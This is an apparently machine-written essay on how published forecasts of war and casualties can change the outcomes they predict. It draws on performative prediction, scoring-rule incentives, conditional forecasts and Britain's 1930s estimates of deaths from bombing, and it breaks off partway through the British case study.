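# How published forecasts of war and casualties change the conflicts they describe

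## How a forecast of war can change the war

A public forecast that a war will start, spread or kill a given number of people can change the war, because people whose decisions affect the outcome can read the forecast and respond to it. A forecast of when Halley's comet will return has no such effect, because its readers can't change the comet's path. Suppose a government announces that a neighbour's army will probably cross the border within a month. The neighbour's generals may cancel the attack or bring it forward. Reservists report for duty, families leave the border towns and investors sell assets.

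A published forecast can change the outcome it predicts, an effect researchers call performativity. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would itself cause economic activity and so change the result. A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the predicted outcome more likely. For example, when a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. A forecast is self-defeating if publishing it makes the outcome less likely, as when a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear and drivers switch to it and fill it up. A forecast that is still correct after everyone has reacted to it is called self-consistent. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative,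 Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate forecasts of social events are always possible, though often undesirable.

### From the bank run to relations between states

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" and explained it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with a parable about an invented bank. The Last National Bank is doing well in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Even a healthy bank lends out much of what its customers deposit, so it cannot repay everybody on the same day. Depositors who believe the rumour queue for their money, the queue convinces more depositors, and within two days the bank has failed. Without the rumour, it would have survived for years. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In a footnote, he names the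 opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so much that the prediction does not come true, but he does not discuss it further.

The essay discusses war in only a few lines, but the mechanism they describe recurs in almost every later discussion. People in two countries come to believe that war between them is "inevitable". Each government answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones of its own, stockpiles and armies grow, and the expectation of war helps to bring it about. Even if nobody wants a war, it is enough that each side reads the other's precautions as a threat.

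Merton's definition is too narrow for forecasts of war because it requires the belief to be false at the start. Someone telling the story of the bank run can stipulate that the bank was solvent, but historians may long disagree about whether two hostile governments would have gone to war anyway. Michael Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, narrows the term further by requiring that some of the people involved fail to see that their own belief helped produce the result, as when depositors conclude that the bank was unsound all along. That condition would exclude the common case of a government that publishes a warning because it hopes to change what happens. The broader definition, which requires only that publication raise or lower the chance of the outcome, covers both cases.

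Merton also thought that institutions could break the loop. American bank suspensions averaged 2,276 a year in the years around the 1929 crash and 28 a year in the twelve years after the government began to insure deposits. The comparison is rough, since other banking laws took effect in the same period and the economy eventually recovered, but the reasoning is sound, because an insured depositor who hears a rumour about a bank can safely leave money there. States have no equivalent insurance. An alliance offers some protection, but a government that does nothing when it hears that an attack is coming risks losing far more than a depositor does.

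The political scientist David Patrick Houghton (2009) applied the idea to war and peace in *The Role Of Self-Fulfilling And Self-Negating Prophecies In International Relations*. He argues that the theories of the democratic peace (democracies do not fight one another) and the commercial peace (trade makes war less likely) each have a self-fulfilling character, and that neither is true or false in a timeless sense. For instance, if leaders believe that democracies never attack each other, they have little reason to arm against a democratic neighbour, the neighbour sees no threat, and the peace holds. Houghton regards a third theory, the clash of civilizations (cultural blocs will be the main antagonists in world politics), as self-negating at present, but argues that it could become self-fulfilling if enough of the relevant people come to believe it.

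Theories like these, however, spread through universities and ministries over decades. It is hard to tell when a foreign minister began to act on the democratic peace, or what the minister would have done otherwise. A forecast that names a date or a number is easier to study because it is published on a particular day, and researchers can compare its readers' behaviour before and after.

### What a forecast of war can be about

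An escalation forecast estimates how likely a war is to start, spread or intensify, or predicts when or how it will. Its most important readers are those who could still prevent the war or prepare for it. Other forecasts take the war as given and predict who will win, how long the fighting will last or whether a capital will hold. These matter to anyone deciding whether to attack, resist or send help. A casualty forecast estimates how many people a war would kill or wound, and it tends to have the most influence on voters, legislators and the officials who have to find hospital beds.

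The word "casualties" covers both the killed and the wounded, but it is often confused with "deaths." If a war wounds three people for every one it kills, a forecast of 10,000 casualties is a forecast of 2,500 deaths, and a newspaper that reports it as 10,000 deaths overstates the predicted death toll by a factor of four. Some forecasters avoid this problem by predicting only deaths. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) invited teams of researchers to predict fatalities in armed conflict as the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish body that counts such deaths, would later report them. The teams had to supply a spread of possible values, because most earlier efforts had offered a single number with no measure of uncertainty.

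The organisers link the demand for such forecasts to a 2017 report in which the World Bank and the United Nations called for "early warning-early action". That aim can conflict with the usual practice of judging forecasts by their accuracy. If officials read a projection of 5,000 deaths, evacuate a district and hold the toll to 1,000, the forecast will have served its purpose but been too high by a factor of five. The war may still have begun when predicted, since performativity may change how much harm a war does without changing whether it happens.

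### Effects on an adversary

Governments most often hope that a forecast of war will deter it. A forecast of attack shows the would-be attacker that others expect the attack and may already be organising a response, and a forecast of heavy losses gives the attacker's generals a reason to doubt that war would be worthwhile. American officials hoped for something like this when they publicly warned, in the winter of 2021–22, that Russia would invade Ukraine. Forecasts can also encourage an attack, because a hesitant attacker has less reason to hold back if experts publicly predict that the defender will collapse in a few days.

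Publishing a forecast can also deprive an attacker of surprise. In *Michael Handel, October 7, and the Theory of Surprise* (Military Strategy Magazine), James Wirtz explains that surprise is especially valuable to the weaker side, because a small force can reach objectives against an absent or sleeping opponent that it could never reach in a fight. His example is the Hamas attack on Israel of October 7, 2023, in which about 4,000 raiders broke through the border in some 30 places. Wirtz argues that they had no prospect of taking and holding ground against an alert army, so a warning that Israel believed would have ruined the plan.

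It is hard to get someone to believe such a warning. Israeli intelligence reportedly had a copy of the plan at least a year earlier, and an analyst reported in July 2023 that Hamas was training for parts of it. Officers dismissed the signs because they thought such an attack was beyond Hamas's abilities. Wirtz draws on what the scholar Michael Handel called the risk paradox. The bolder an operation, the less likely it looks to the intended victim, and so the safer it becomes for the attacker. These warnings were secret, but a published forecast of a reckless attack is hard to believe for the same reason.

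An adversary who takes a forecast seriously can try to falsify it. *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (2011) gives a method for projecting the course of fatal attacks in Afghan and Iraqi provinces from earlier ones, and it acknowledges the objection that insurgents who learn of the projection can behave differently. This is probably a bigger problem when one commander makes the decisions and can change the date of an attack overnight than when dozens of small cells would each have to hear of the forecast, care about it and change their habits.

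More dangerously, a forecast with a date in it can give one side a reason to strike before that date arrives. In early March 1914 the Cologne Gazette printed a long article, apparently by its St Petersburg correspondent, arguing that Russia was not yet fit for war but would be ready in the autumn of 1917. J. Ellis Barker wrote in a British review that some German journals responded by calling for a larger army, and some for an attack before the Russians had finished preparing. A New Zealand newspaper reprinted his account that August as *Is Russia Ready?* The quarrel was widely reported. Officials in Berlin disowned the article, and within days their denial had reached provincial New Zealand in the Taranaki Daily News' *A War Scare* (1914). A cable printed under the headline *Prepare for War!* reported that the Tsar had written to the Kaiser to deny that Russia was arming against Germany,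 while another, *Russia Strongly Prepared*, relayed a St Petersburg paper's boast that Russian defensive strategy was "no longer passive". The date and some of the calls to act on it were public, but the conversations that counted took place in private, where Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, was making much the same forecast. Niall Ferguson, in a text that appears on the teaching site Schools History as *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war*, quotes Moltke warning his Austrian counterpart in May that waiting would reduce their chances, and telling the German foreign secretary a few weeks later that Russia would complete its armaments in two or three years. Moltke saw no alternative to a preventive war.

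Finally, a forecast can show an adversary what the other side fears. When politicians in a democracy argue in public over how many of their soldiers would die, an enemy learns that inflicting casualties may be the way to beat them, and can plan to inflict as many as possible or threaten to. An inflated estimate reveals this fear just as well as an accurate one.

### Effects at home and among allies

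The people a forecast is meant to protect also react, often faster than the enemy. For governments that expect an attack, the useful reaction is to prepare by calling up reserves, stocking blood and fuel, moving children out of cities and asking allies for weapons. Preparations may deter the attack if they are visible enough, and if it comes anyway, fewer people die than the forecaster projected. But the enemy may mistake the movement of trains and reservists for the start of an offensive, as in the arms race Merton described.

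Governments fear that a forecast of war will drive people out and damage the economy. Residents who can afford to leave do so, airlines cancel routes, insurers raise premiums and lenders charge higher interest. All this can happen without an invasion, and the threatened country bears the losses. A forecast can therefore help prevent the war it predicts and still do serious damage, and a hostile government may achieve some of its aims by massing troops and letting others forecast an attack.

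Public support for a war depends partly on how many casualties people expect. A high casualty forecast can turn voters against an attack that their government is planning. It can also make the war look more successful afterward, because 500 dead soldiers seem few to a public that expected 5,000. Forecasts of how the fighting will go can also affect whether allies send aid. A government that expects its ally to lose within a week has little reason to send weapons that the victor would capture, and without them the ally is more likely to lose.

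### Telling influence from coincidence

A list of possible effects is not evidence that any of them occurred. For a particular forecast, the claim that it changed a war holds up only if the answer to each of three questions is yes:

1. Did the forecast reach the actor whose decision mattered?
2. Did the actor change course because of the forecast, and not because of the facts behind it?
3. Did that change alter the outcome?

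Biggs notes that self-fulfilling prophecies are difficult to demonstrate empirically, and in war most of the difficulty lies in the second question. A forecast and a reaction can have a common cause. When tanks gather at a border, analysts predict an invasion and the neighbouring army mobilises, but the army may have mobilised because its own scouts saw the tanks. The Hamas case fails on this question because the Israeli officers who received the warnings did not change course.

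The Cologne Gazette's forecast passes the first question easily but fails the next, because Moltke hardly needed a newspaper to inform him about the Russian army. His memorandum to the Chancellor of 29 July 1914 pressed for mobilisation against Russia. *German History in Documents and Images*, which publishes the memorandum as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, connects it with a fatalism among military leaders who thought that Germany's position had been weakening since the start of the century. Mombauer, in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, also describes officers who wanted to fight before war "ceased to be a viable option". This anxiety was too old to have come from an article in March 1914, though the article may have spread it among the public.

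It is uncertain whether even the private forecast that time was against Germany helped cause the First World War. The historian Fritz Fischer held that this belief helped to produce a strong drive to fight before 1917. Marc Trachtenberg, in an essay discussed on H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for diplomatic historians, agrees that the war was preventive but finds many of Fischer's readings of the documents overdrawn. A contributor to Military Strategy Magazine instead emphasises the great powers' habit of using deterrence and armed threats to outmanoeuvre their rivals, and treats the arms race as a result of that habit.

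The third question also asks for something that nobody can observe, which is what would have happened without the forecast. This makes a failed forecast especially hard to interpret. Merton noted that a prophet whose false prophecy comes true will cite events as proof of having been right from the beginning. A forecaster whose prophecy fails has a matching excuse: the warning worked. Sometimes it did. But suppose that an institute announces a 70 percent chance of war within the year and no war comes. At least three histories fit, here with invented numbers:

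| What was going on | Chance of war if the institute had kept quiet | Chance of war after publication | Chance of peace after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast was wrong | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| The forecast was right, and the less likely outcome occurred | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| The forecast was self-defeating | 70% | 20% | 80% |

A year of peace is some evidence against the explanation in the middle row, but it barely helps distinguish between the other two. The institute would see peace 90 percent of the time if it had been wrong and 80 percent of the time if it had prevented a war. Someone who started out thinking these two explanations equally likely should now think error very slightly more likely. To distinguish them more confidently, a historian needs evidence from inside the adversary's government, such as an order to attack, a later order cancelling it, and some record of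 why it was cancelled.

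## Whether a published forecast can still be correct

Suppose an institute wants to publish a probability of war, p, that will still be right after generals, ministers and investors have read it. Let f(p) be the true probability of war once people have reacted, meaning the probability a well-informed observer would give at that point. If nobody pays attention to the institute, f(p) is the same whatever it publishes, so it can announce its private estimate. Otherwise it needs a number for which f(p) = p. This is a self-consistent forecast, which mathematicians call a fixed point of f.

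### Morgenstern's objection and the replies of 1954

Morgenstern believed in 1928 that people's reactions to any widely accepted forecast would make it fail. He compared the problem to the contest between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, in which each man changes his plans when he guesses what the other will do. A forecaster can correct for the public's reaction, but then the public reacts to the corrected forecast, and so on without obvious end. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that he thought this problem affected social predictions in general, and that economic theory and statistics could not solve it by themselves. W. L. Crum of the Harvard Economic Service, whose methods Morgenstern had attacked, later said that in the summer of 1929 he suppressed an assistant's finding that a sharp downturn was imminent because he feared that publishing it would hurt the markets.

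In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, showed that the chain of corrections can end. They assumed that f is continuous, so that a small change in the published number never makes the outcome jump. In a square graph with the published probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, the two are equal along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. Because probabilities lie between zero and one, the curve for f starts at the left edge on or above the diagonal and ends at the right edge on or below it. The curve has no breaks, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast is correct.

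Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events is working out what would happen if the forecast stayed secret. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that their forecaster also has to know how the outcome would change with each possible published forecast, which depends on how far people believe it. The forecast that would still be correct once published is therefore different for an institute that the public half trusts than for one that it trusts completely. An institute may be unable to find that forecast even if it exists, and it may not exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies there may be no correct public prediction unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

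### Three patterns of reaction

Suppose first that warnings of war reduce the risk gradually, with f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p. Each time the institute raises its forecast by ten percentage points, it alarms enough people to lower the actual risk by five. If it publishes 0.6, the risk falls to 0.3 and the forecast is too high. If it publishes 0.3, the risk is 0.45 and the forecast is too low. Setting p = 0.6 − 0.5p gives 1.5p = 0.6, so the only self-consistent forecast is 0.4. If the risk would have been 0.6 without a published forecast, publishing 0.4 lowers it by a third, so a forecast can be self-defeating, in that it makes the war it warns of less likely, and still be correct.

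An institute that did not know f could find 0.4 by trial and error, each time publishing the risk that followed its previous forecast. Starting from 0.6, it would publish 0.3, then 0.45, 0.375 and 0.4125, halving the error at each step. But it would need a series of crises in which people reacted to forecasts in the same way.

Reactions to warnings of war are often less gradual, because a government either mobilises or doesn't. Suppose an ally sends a brigade if the forecast is above 0.5, which cuts the risk from 0.7 to 0.2, and otherwise stays at home. No forecast is then self-consistent, because publishing 0.7 lowers the risk to 0.2 and publishing 0.2 leaves it at 0.7. The 1954 argument does not apply because f is discontinuous and jumps over the diagonal.

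The jump matters less if the institute is unsure where it is. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that a forecaster can average over its uncertainty about the reaction and use the average as f. If the ally's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the institute's best estimate of the risk falls from 0.7 to 0.2 as the published forecast rises across that range, and the two are equal at about 0.49. The ally will still either send the brigade or not, so the risk will end up at 0.2 or 0.7. Publishing 0.49 is correct only in the sense that it matches what the institute knows.

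Forecasts can also push the risk in the direction they predict. For example, f might be 0.1 when p is below 0.3 and 0.8 when p is above 0.7, with a straight line in between, because armies stay in barracks after a reassuring forecast but begin competing mobilisations of the kind Merton described after an alarming one. Three forecasts are then self-consistent: 0.1, about 0.57 and 0.8. The middle one is unstable, because on the sloping stretch each point of change in the forecast moves the risk by 1.75 points. An institute that started at 0.5 and kept revising its forecast to match the resulting risk would publish 0.45, 0.36 and 0.21 before settling at 0.1. If it started at 0.6, its forecasts would rise to 0.8. Both final forecasts would be correct, but the institute's first guess would have helped to decide whether war became likely.

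Palacio-Vera explains such differences by how people respond to what they expect others to do. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy, and "trackers" do the same, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits in the population, the model has a single stable outcome, and a forecaster who can make a correct private prediction can also make a correct public one without knowing how far people will believe it. If nearly everyone is a tracker, a forecast that people fully believe can come true even though the private prediction was wrong, and the forecaster's credibility becomes the main obstacle to correct public prediction. Two governments that would each mobilise only if they expected the other to do so are trackers, so a trusted forecaster has the most power over the outcome, and the most reason for caution, in a crisis between them.

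### Accuracy on average

Machine learning researchers took up the subject in 2020 under the name "performative prediction", because the models they train change the data later used to judge those models. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two examples from hospitals. If a model predicts that a patient will probably be readmitted, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents it, and the prediction then looks wrong in the hospital's records. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death makes the prediction look correct.

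Researchers distinguish two goals for a forecaster. A forecast is "performatively stable" if no other forecast would better fit the events that follow its publication. For a single probability, this means that the event has the stated probability once the forecast is published. A forecast is "performatively optimal" if no other forecast would have a smaller error, when each is judged against the events that would follow its own publication. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to reduce error, learning how the world is and steering it towards a state that is easier to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that stability is much easier to check than optimality. A forecaster can check stability by comparing the forecast with the events that followed it, but checking optimality requires knowing what would have followed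 every other possible forecast.

Perdomo proved in 2025 that a forecaster who randomises and learns from many rounds can always achieve a certain kind of accuracy, even if f has jumps. In the case of the allied brigade, the institute could publish 0.50 in about 61 percent of crises and 0.51 in the rest. The ally would send the brigade only after the higher number. The average forecast would be 0.504, and war would break out in 50.4 percent of the crises.

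The forecaster can find suitable forecasts without knowing f by using an existing procedure called K29. For each number it might publish next, the forecaster adds up its past errors, giving more weight to those from similar forecasts. The total is positive if forecasts near that number have been too low and negative if they have been too high. The forecaster publishes a number whose total is zero or, if there is none, the highest or lowest number allowed. This prevents errors in one direction from building up for long, whatever happens next. After n rounds, the forecaster makes each new forecast using one of its earlier forecasting rules, picked at random. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

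This kind of accuracy would not be much use to a government on the brink of war. In the brigade example, the risk is 0.7 after every forecast of 0.50 and 0.2 after every forecast of 0.51. The guarantee covers only tests of accuracy that treat nearly identical forecasts alike, but the ally responds to 0.50 and 0.51 in completely different ways. The guarantee also needs many rounds of forecasting. A programme that issues monthly forecasts for hundreds of districts could collect enough, but an institute that warns of one particular invasion has only one.

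Perdomo also shows that accurate forecasts can be undesirable. In his example, people go along with almost anything the forecaster publishes. If the forecast is 0.5 or lower, the true probability is one percentage point above it, and if the forecast is higher, the true probability is one point below it. The only way to be accurate on average is to alternate between 0.5 and a number just above it. The event then has about a 50 percent chance of happening, and the average squared error, at about 0.25, is as large as any forecast could produce. Publishing 0 would reduce the probability to 1 percent and the squared error to 0.01. If the event is a war, publishing 0 is clearly better, even though the forecast is one point too low. But publishing 1 would make war 99 percent likely and give the same squared error of 0.01. Perdomo argues that forecasters should reconsider what their predictions are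 for, and he notes that the measure of loss can include the outcome as well as the error.

### How the best score can lead to war

A scoring rule grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. A common one takes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting war as 1 and peace as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who publishes p should expect a penalty of

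(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true probability. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, from zero if war or peace is certain to a maximum of 0.25 at even odds. If the forecast has no influence, the forecaster cannot change the second term and minimises the first by reporting the true probability. Scoring rules that reward honesty like this are called proper. But if the forecast does have influence, the forecaster can also improve the score by making either war or peace more certain.

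In the earlier case, reassuring forecasts keep the risk at 0.1 and alarming ones raise it to 0.8. A self-consistent forecast p has no inaccuracy, so its penalty is p(1 − p). In a second case, alarming forecasts raise the risk to 0.95 instead, and the risk still rises in a straight line for forecasts between 0.3 and 0.7.

| Risk after an alarming forecast | Self-consistent forecasts | Expected penalty for each |
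|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1, 0.57, 0.8 | 0.09, 0.25, 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.1, 0.48, 0.95 | 0.09, 0.25, 0.0475 |

A forecaster who knows f and wants only a good score will publish 0.1 if an alarm would raise the risk of war to 0.8, and peace is the likely result. If an alarm would raise the risk to 0.95, the forecaster will publish 0.95, because war is then easier to predict than peace. War will almost certainly follow, even if the forecaster does not want it and publishes nothing untrue.

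Proper scoring rules can also reward forecasts that are slightly untrue. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper rule there are reactions under which the best-scoring forecast is not self-consistent, even when exactly one self-consistent forecast exists. They also proved that when reactions vary smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it rules some outcome out. With f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, for example, the honest forecast of 0.4 has an expected penalty of 0.24. Publishing 0.425 instead lowers the risk to 0.3875, which makes peace a little more certain and cuts the penalty slightly, to 0.23875. The distortion can be larger. In their simulations with five possible outcomes, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring set of probabilities and the true one averaged 0.10.

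For questions with two possible answers, they found rules that make this inaccuracy as small as one likes, but these rules reward accuracy very unevenly. In their example, a human expert would earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. Where several forecasts are self-consistent, a forecaster under such a rule would still prefer either the highest or the lowest. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the inaccuracy arbitrarily small, so the approach doesn't work for any forecast that distinguishes between peace, a limited attack and a full invasion.

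*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies a simple model in which the true probability of an event moves part of the way towards the forecast. If the risk starts at 60 percent and moves a quarter of the way, a forecaster penalised by squared error does best to publish 65 percent. Chan proposes paying forecasters a flat salary and penalising them if an audit finds that they misreported. Chan acknowledges that this requires an auditor who can tell a misreport from an honest estimate. In a crisis between states, an auditor who knew the true risk of war well enough to do this could make the forecast instead.

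Another remedy is to have the forecaster treat the world's reaction as given, choose the forecast that fits it best, and repeat. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this leads to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions and removes the forecaster's incentive to favor one over another. But if forecasts of peace and war are both self-consistent, the result depends on where the forecaster starts.

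These results all concern incentives, and a human forecaster would need to know a lot about f to exploit them. But they show that a record of accuracy is weak evidence that a forecaster is harmless, because an influential institute could earn one by forecasting wars that it had helped to start.

### Forecasting each possible decision

The most widely discussed remedy is the conditional forecast, in which the institute gives a probability of war for each action a government is considering and leaves the choice to the government. In the brigade example, no single number could be correct, so the institute would publish a risk of 0.2 if the ally sends the brigade and 0.7 if it doesn't. If the ally reads this and sends the brigade, the risk is 0.2 and the forecast is correct.

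*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid-19 example. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one-half, and distancing always prevents those infections. Any unconditional forecast is wrong in this case. A conditional forecast of many infections without distancing and few with it is right, and it remains right after officials act on it.

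Their first theorem applies when the forecaster knows which things influence which, but not how strongly. A correct conditional forecast is then guaranteed to exist if and only if the condition blocks every path by which the forecast could affect the outcome. In the brigade example, the condition "if the ally sends the brigade" is enough if the forecast affects the risk of war only through the ally's decision. If the forecast also leads investors to sell the threatened country's bonds, and the resulting shortage of money weakens its army, the institute's condition would also have to specify what investors do.

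A hidden factor that affects both the ally's decision and the chance of war can also make a forecast wrong. Suppose the ally decides whether to send the brigade partly on reports from its spies in the enemy's capital. If it sends the brigade after a reassuring forecast, the spies have probably seen something alarming, whereas after an alarming forecast it may simply be responding to the forecast. War is therefore more likely in the first case, even though the action is the same, so no single probability of war "if the ally sends the brigade" can be right in both cases.

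Even where the theorem's condition holds, the forecaster may have a reason to lie. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, and Boeken and colleagues both use an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, adapted here to a crisis. Suppose that negotiation would give a 50 percent chance of peace and threats a 25 percent chance, and that the government will choose whichever looks more likely to bring peace. If the forecaster is honest, the government negotiates and the expected penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely puts the chance of peace after negotiation at 20 percent, the government makes threats. The chance of war rises from 50 to 75 percent, but the forecaster's expected penalty falls to 0.1875 because the outcome is easier to predict. Nobody will catch the lie, because the government never negotiates. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot solve this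 problem in general.

Hudson proposes having at least two forecasters compete. Each receives the difference between its own score and the average score of the others. A forecaster therefore gains nothing by steering the government towards a more predictable action, because everybody's score improves equally. For each action, the government takes the most favourable forecast it receives, then chooses the action with the best one. A forecaster who exaggerates the merits of a bad action loses to a rival who is honest about it, and one who understates the merits of the best action cannot prevent an honest rival from recommending it. Hudson proves that this leads the government to the action it would prefer if it knew the truth, and small simulations supported the approach. The main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, but rival institutes in a real crisis are more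 likely to share the same gaps in their knowledge.

Other solutions are harder to apply to war. One requires the decision-maker to give every possible action some chance of being chosen, so that a false forecast about any of them might be exposed. A government can't sensibly commit to deciding at random whether to issue an ultimatum. Boeken and colleagues propose estimating how far the forecast was from the truth and scoring only that, but their estimates need at least two observed outcomes for each action taken, and a particular war provides only one.

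### When the adversary reads the forecast

Conditional forecasts suit a public health agency better than a threatened state, because a virus does not react to a forecast. In a conflict, the adversary can read the forecast and decide differently because of it, even if the defender's action stays the same. A forecast conditional only on the defender's action is then no longer guaranteed to stay correct after publication, according to the theorem of Boeken and colleagues.

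Suppose the institute privately puts the risk at 0.2 if the brigade arrives, and publishes that figure. The adversary reads it, concludes that the defenders will relax once the brigade is in place, and becomes more willing to attack. Let the risk with the brigade present be 0.45 − 0.5p, where p is the published figure for that case. Publishing 0.2 produces a risk of 0.35, and the self-consistent figure is 0.3. The institute therefore still has the problem it hoped to avoid, and must find a self-consistent figure separately for each action on its list.

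The institute could try to prevent its forecast from influencing the adversary by making the forecast conditional on the adversary's behaviour. This helps with early steps, such as "if the neighbour moves its field hospitals to the border", but the forecast can still influence every decision the adversary makes after that step. If the institute extends the condition to the final decision, the forecast becomes merely a statement that there will be war if the neighbour attacks.

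A published forecast can stay correct and still do harm, because an adversary can learn from it which defensive measures work. Suppose a forecast puts the risk of war at 0.7 if an ally keeps a brigade at home and 0.2 if the ally deploys it. After reading the forecast, the adversary may threaten the ally until it keeps the brigade at home. If the threats affect the risk only by changing the ally's decision, the conditional forecast is still correct, and the risk is 0.7.

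An adversary might also try to prove the forecast wrong by attacking whenever the published risk is 0.5 or less and holding back whenever it is higher. No published probability would then match the risk that results from publishing it. Perdomo's result still applies, because it allows the opponent to see each forecast before acting. But over many rounds the forecasts would have to stay near 0.5, with war following about half the time, and the defender would learn almost nothing from them.

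Few governments would start or abandon a war just to prove a forecast wrong. They have more reason to do something other than what was forecast if it brings a military advantage, such as surprise, and requires little sacrifice. Delaying an attack usually means giving up much less than cancelling it, so a government can more easily falsify a forecast that names a day than one that gives the chance of war within a year. With Covid-19, forecasting over a shorter period gave some protection. Boeken and colleagues mention a group that predicted only a short time ahead, before changes in policy would have much effect on the figures. Short-range forecasts of war have less of this protection, because a government can call off an invasion an hour before it is due to begin.

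The institute could keep its conditional forecast from influencing the adversary at all by giving it to the defending government in secret. If the secret holds and the forecast can affect the outcome only through the government's action, the theorem applies again. The government can prepare, but it loses whatever deterrent effect a public warning would have had.

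## Britain's forecasts of mass death from bombing, 1934 to 1939

In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, where ministers and service chiefs planned for war, assumed that German bombers would attack for sixty days, killing 600,000 people and injuring 1.2 million. It kept these figures secret, but politicians, novelists and film-makers were telling the public that bombing might destroy civilisation. In more than five years of war, enemy action killed about 60,000 British civilians. The forecast may simply have been wrong, or it may have been self-defeating, because the government had spent the last years of peace preparing for the attack it expected.

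### From tons of bombs to 600,000 deaths

The planners multiplied the weight of bombs that Germany could drop in a day by the casualties they expected from each ton and by the number of days. The daily weight came from the Air Staff, the senior planners of the Royal Air Force (RAF), and it rose steeply after Hitler took power. Titmuss (1950), in *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of his official history of wartime social policy, gives the series:

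| Date of estimate | Expected weight of bombs |
|---|---|
| 1922 | 75 tons a day, indefinitely |
| 1924 | 100 tons on the first day, 75 on the second, then 50 a day |
| June 1934 | Up to 150 tons a day |
| January 1937 | 644 tons a day, with perhaps 3,500 on the first day |
| March 1939 | 700 tons a day for the first fortnight |

For the 1937 estimate, the Air Staff assumed that Germany would have 1,710 bombers by April 1939, able to carry 2,250 tons of bombs a day. They subtracted a third for the bombers that would attack France, and then more for bad weather, forced landings and British defences. This left 644 tons a day, compared with three tons in the heaviest German raid on London in the First World War.

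The figure of 50 casualties per ton of bombs dated from 1924, when the Air Staff studied the sixteen night raids that German aeroplanes had made on London in 1917–18. They counted 1,088 casualties from an estimated 21 tons of bombs and rounded the ratio of 52 down to 50. They also assumed that a third of casualties would die, although only a quarter had died in those raids.

Titmuss, in *The Expected Consequences*, finds several faults in this sample. British anti-aircraft shells had caused 130 of the casualties, a rush for a shelter had caused 28, and a disaster at one printing works accounted for another 123. An official history of the air war put the weight of the bombs at about 24.5 tons. Leaving out the casualties from the shells and the rush, and using this higher tonnage, gives about 38 casualties per ton. The ratio for the whole country during the First World War was 16. The Air Staff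 may have seen 50 as a moderate figure for a crowded city, since two daytime raids on London had caused 121 casualties per ton. But the sample was too small to support any precise figure, and by 1937 most of the senior civil servants who used the multiplier did not know where it came from.

The Committee of Imperial Defence supplied the sixty days. Its totals fit a daily weight of 600 tons, which Ferguson (2006), in *The Pity of Peace*, gives as the British estimate for 1936:

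600 tons a day × 50 casualties per ton × 60 days = 1,800,000 casualties.

A third of these casualties would be deaths. The Committee wanted the number so it could estimate the cost of compensating civilians, which came to £120 million.

This calculation assumes that each ton of bombs would cause as many casualties on the sixtieth day as on the first. Titmuss objects that people would have fled, died or gone to hospitals elsewhere, so each ton would have hit fewer people as the bombing went on. In *Preparations*, another chapter of the same history, he reports that evacuation planners proposed in 1934 to move 3.5 million people, about three-quarters of the population of inner London. The casualty forecast therefore did not account for people leaving London, a reaction that other officials were already trying to organise.

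Reports from the Spanish Civil War led British officials to raise their estimate of casualties per ton of bombs. In March 1938, 42 tons of bombs reportedly caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona, and the Home Office's Air Raid Precautions Department adopted a ratio of 72 casualties per ton, including 24 deaths. In about mid-1939 the Home Office received figures for almost the whole war in Barcelona, where 730 tons of bombs had caused an average of only 17.2 casualties per ton. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether all the ministries concerned ever saw these figures.

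### The forecast the public heard

None of the official totals was a published forecast. *References to Unpublished Sources*, a list of the confidential papers used for the official history, traces the 1934 and 1937 tonnages to Chiefs of Staff papers. The Cabinet banned full disclosure of wartime plans and did not relax the ban until after the Munich crisis of September 1938, and then only partly.

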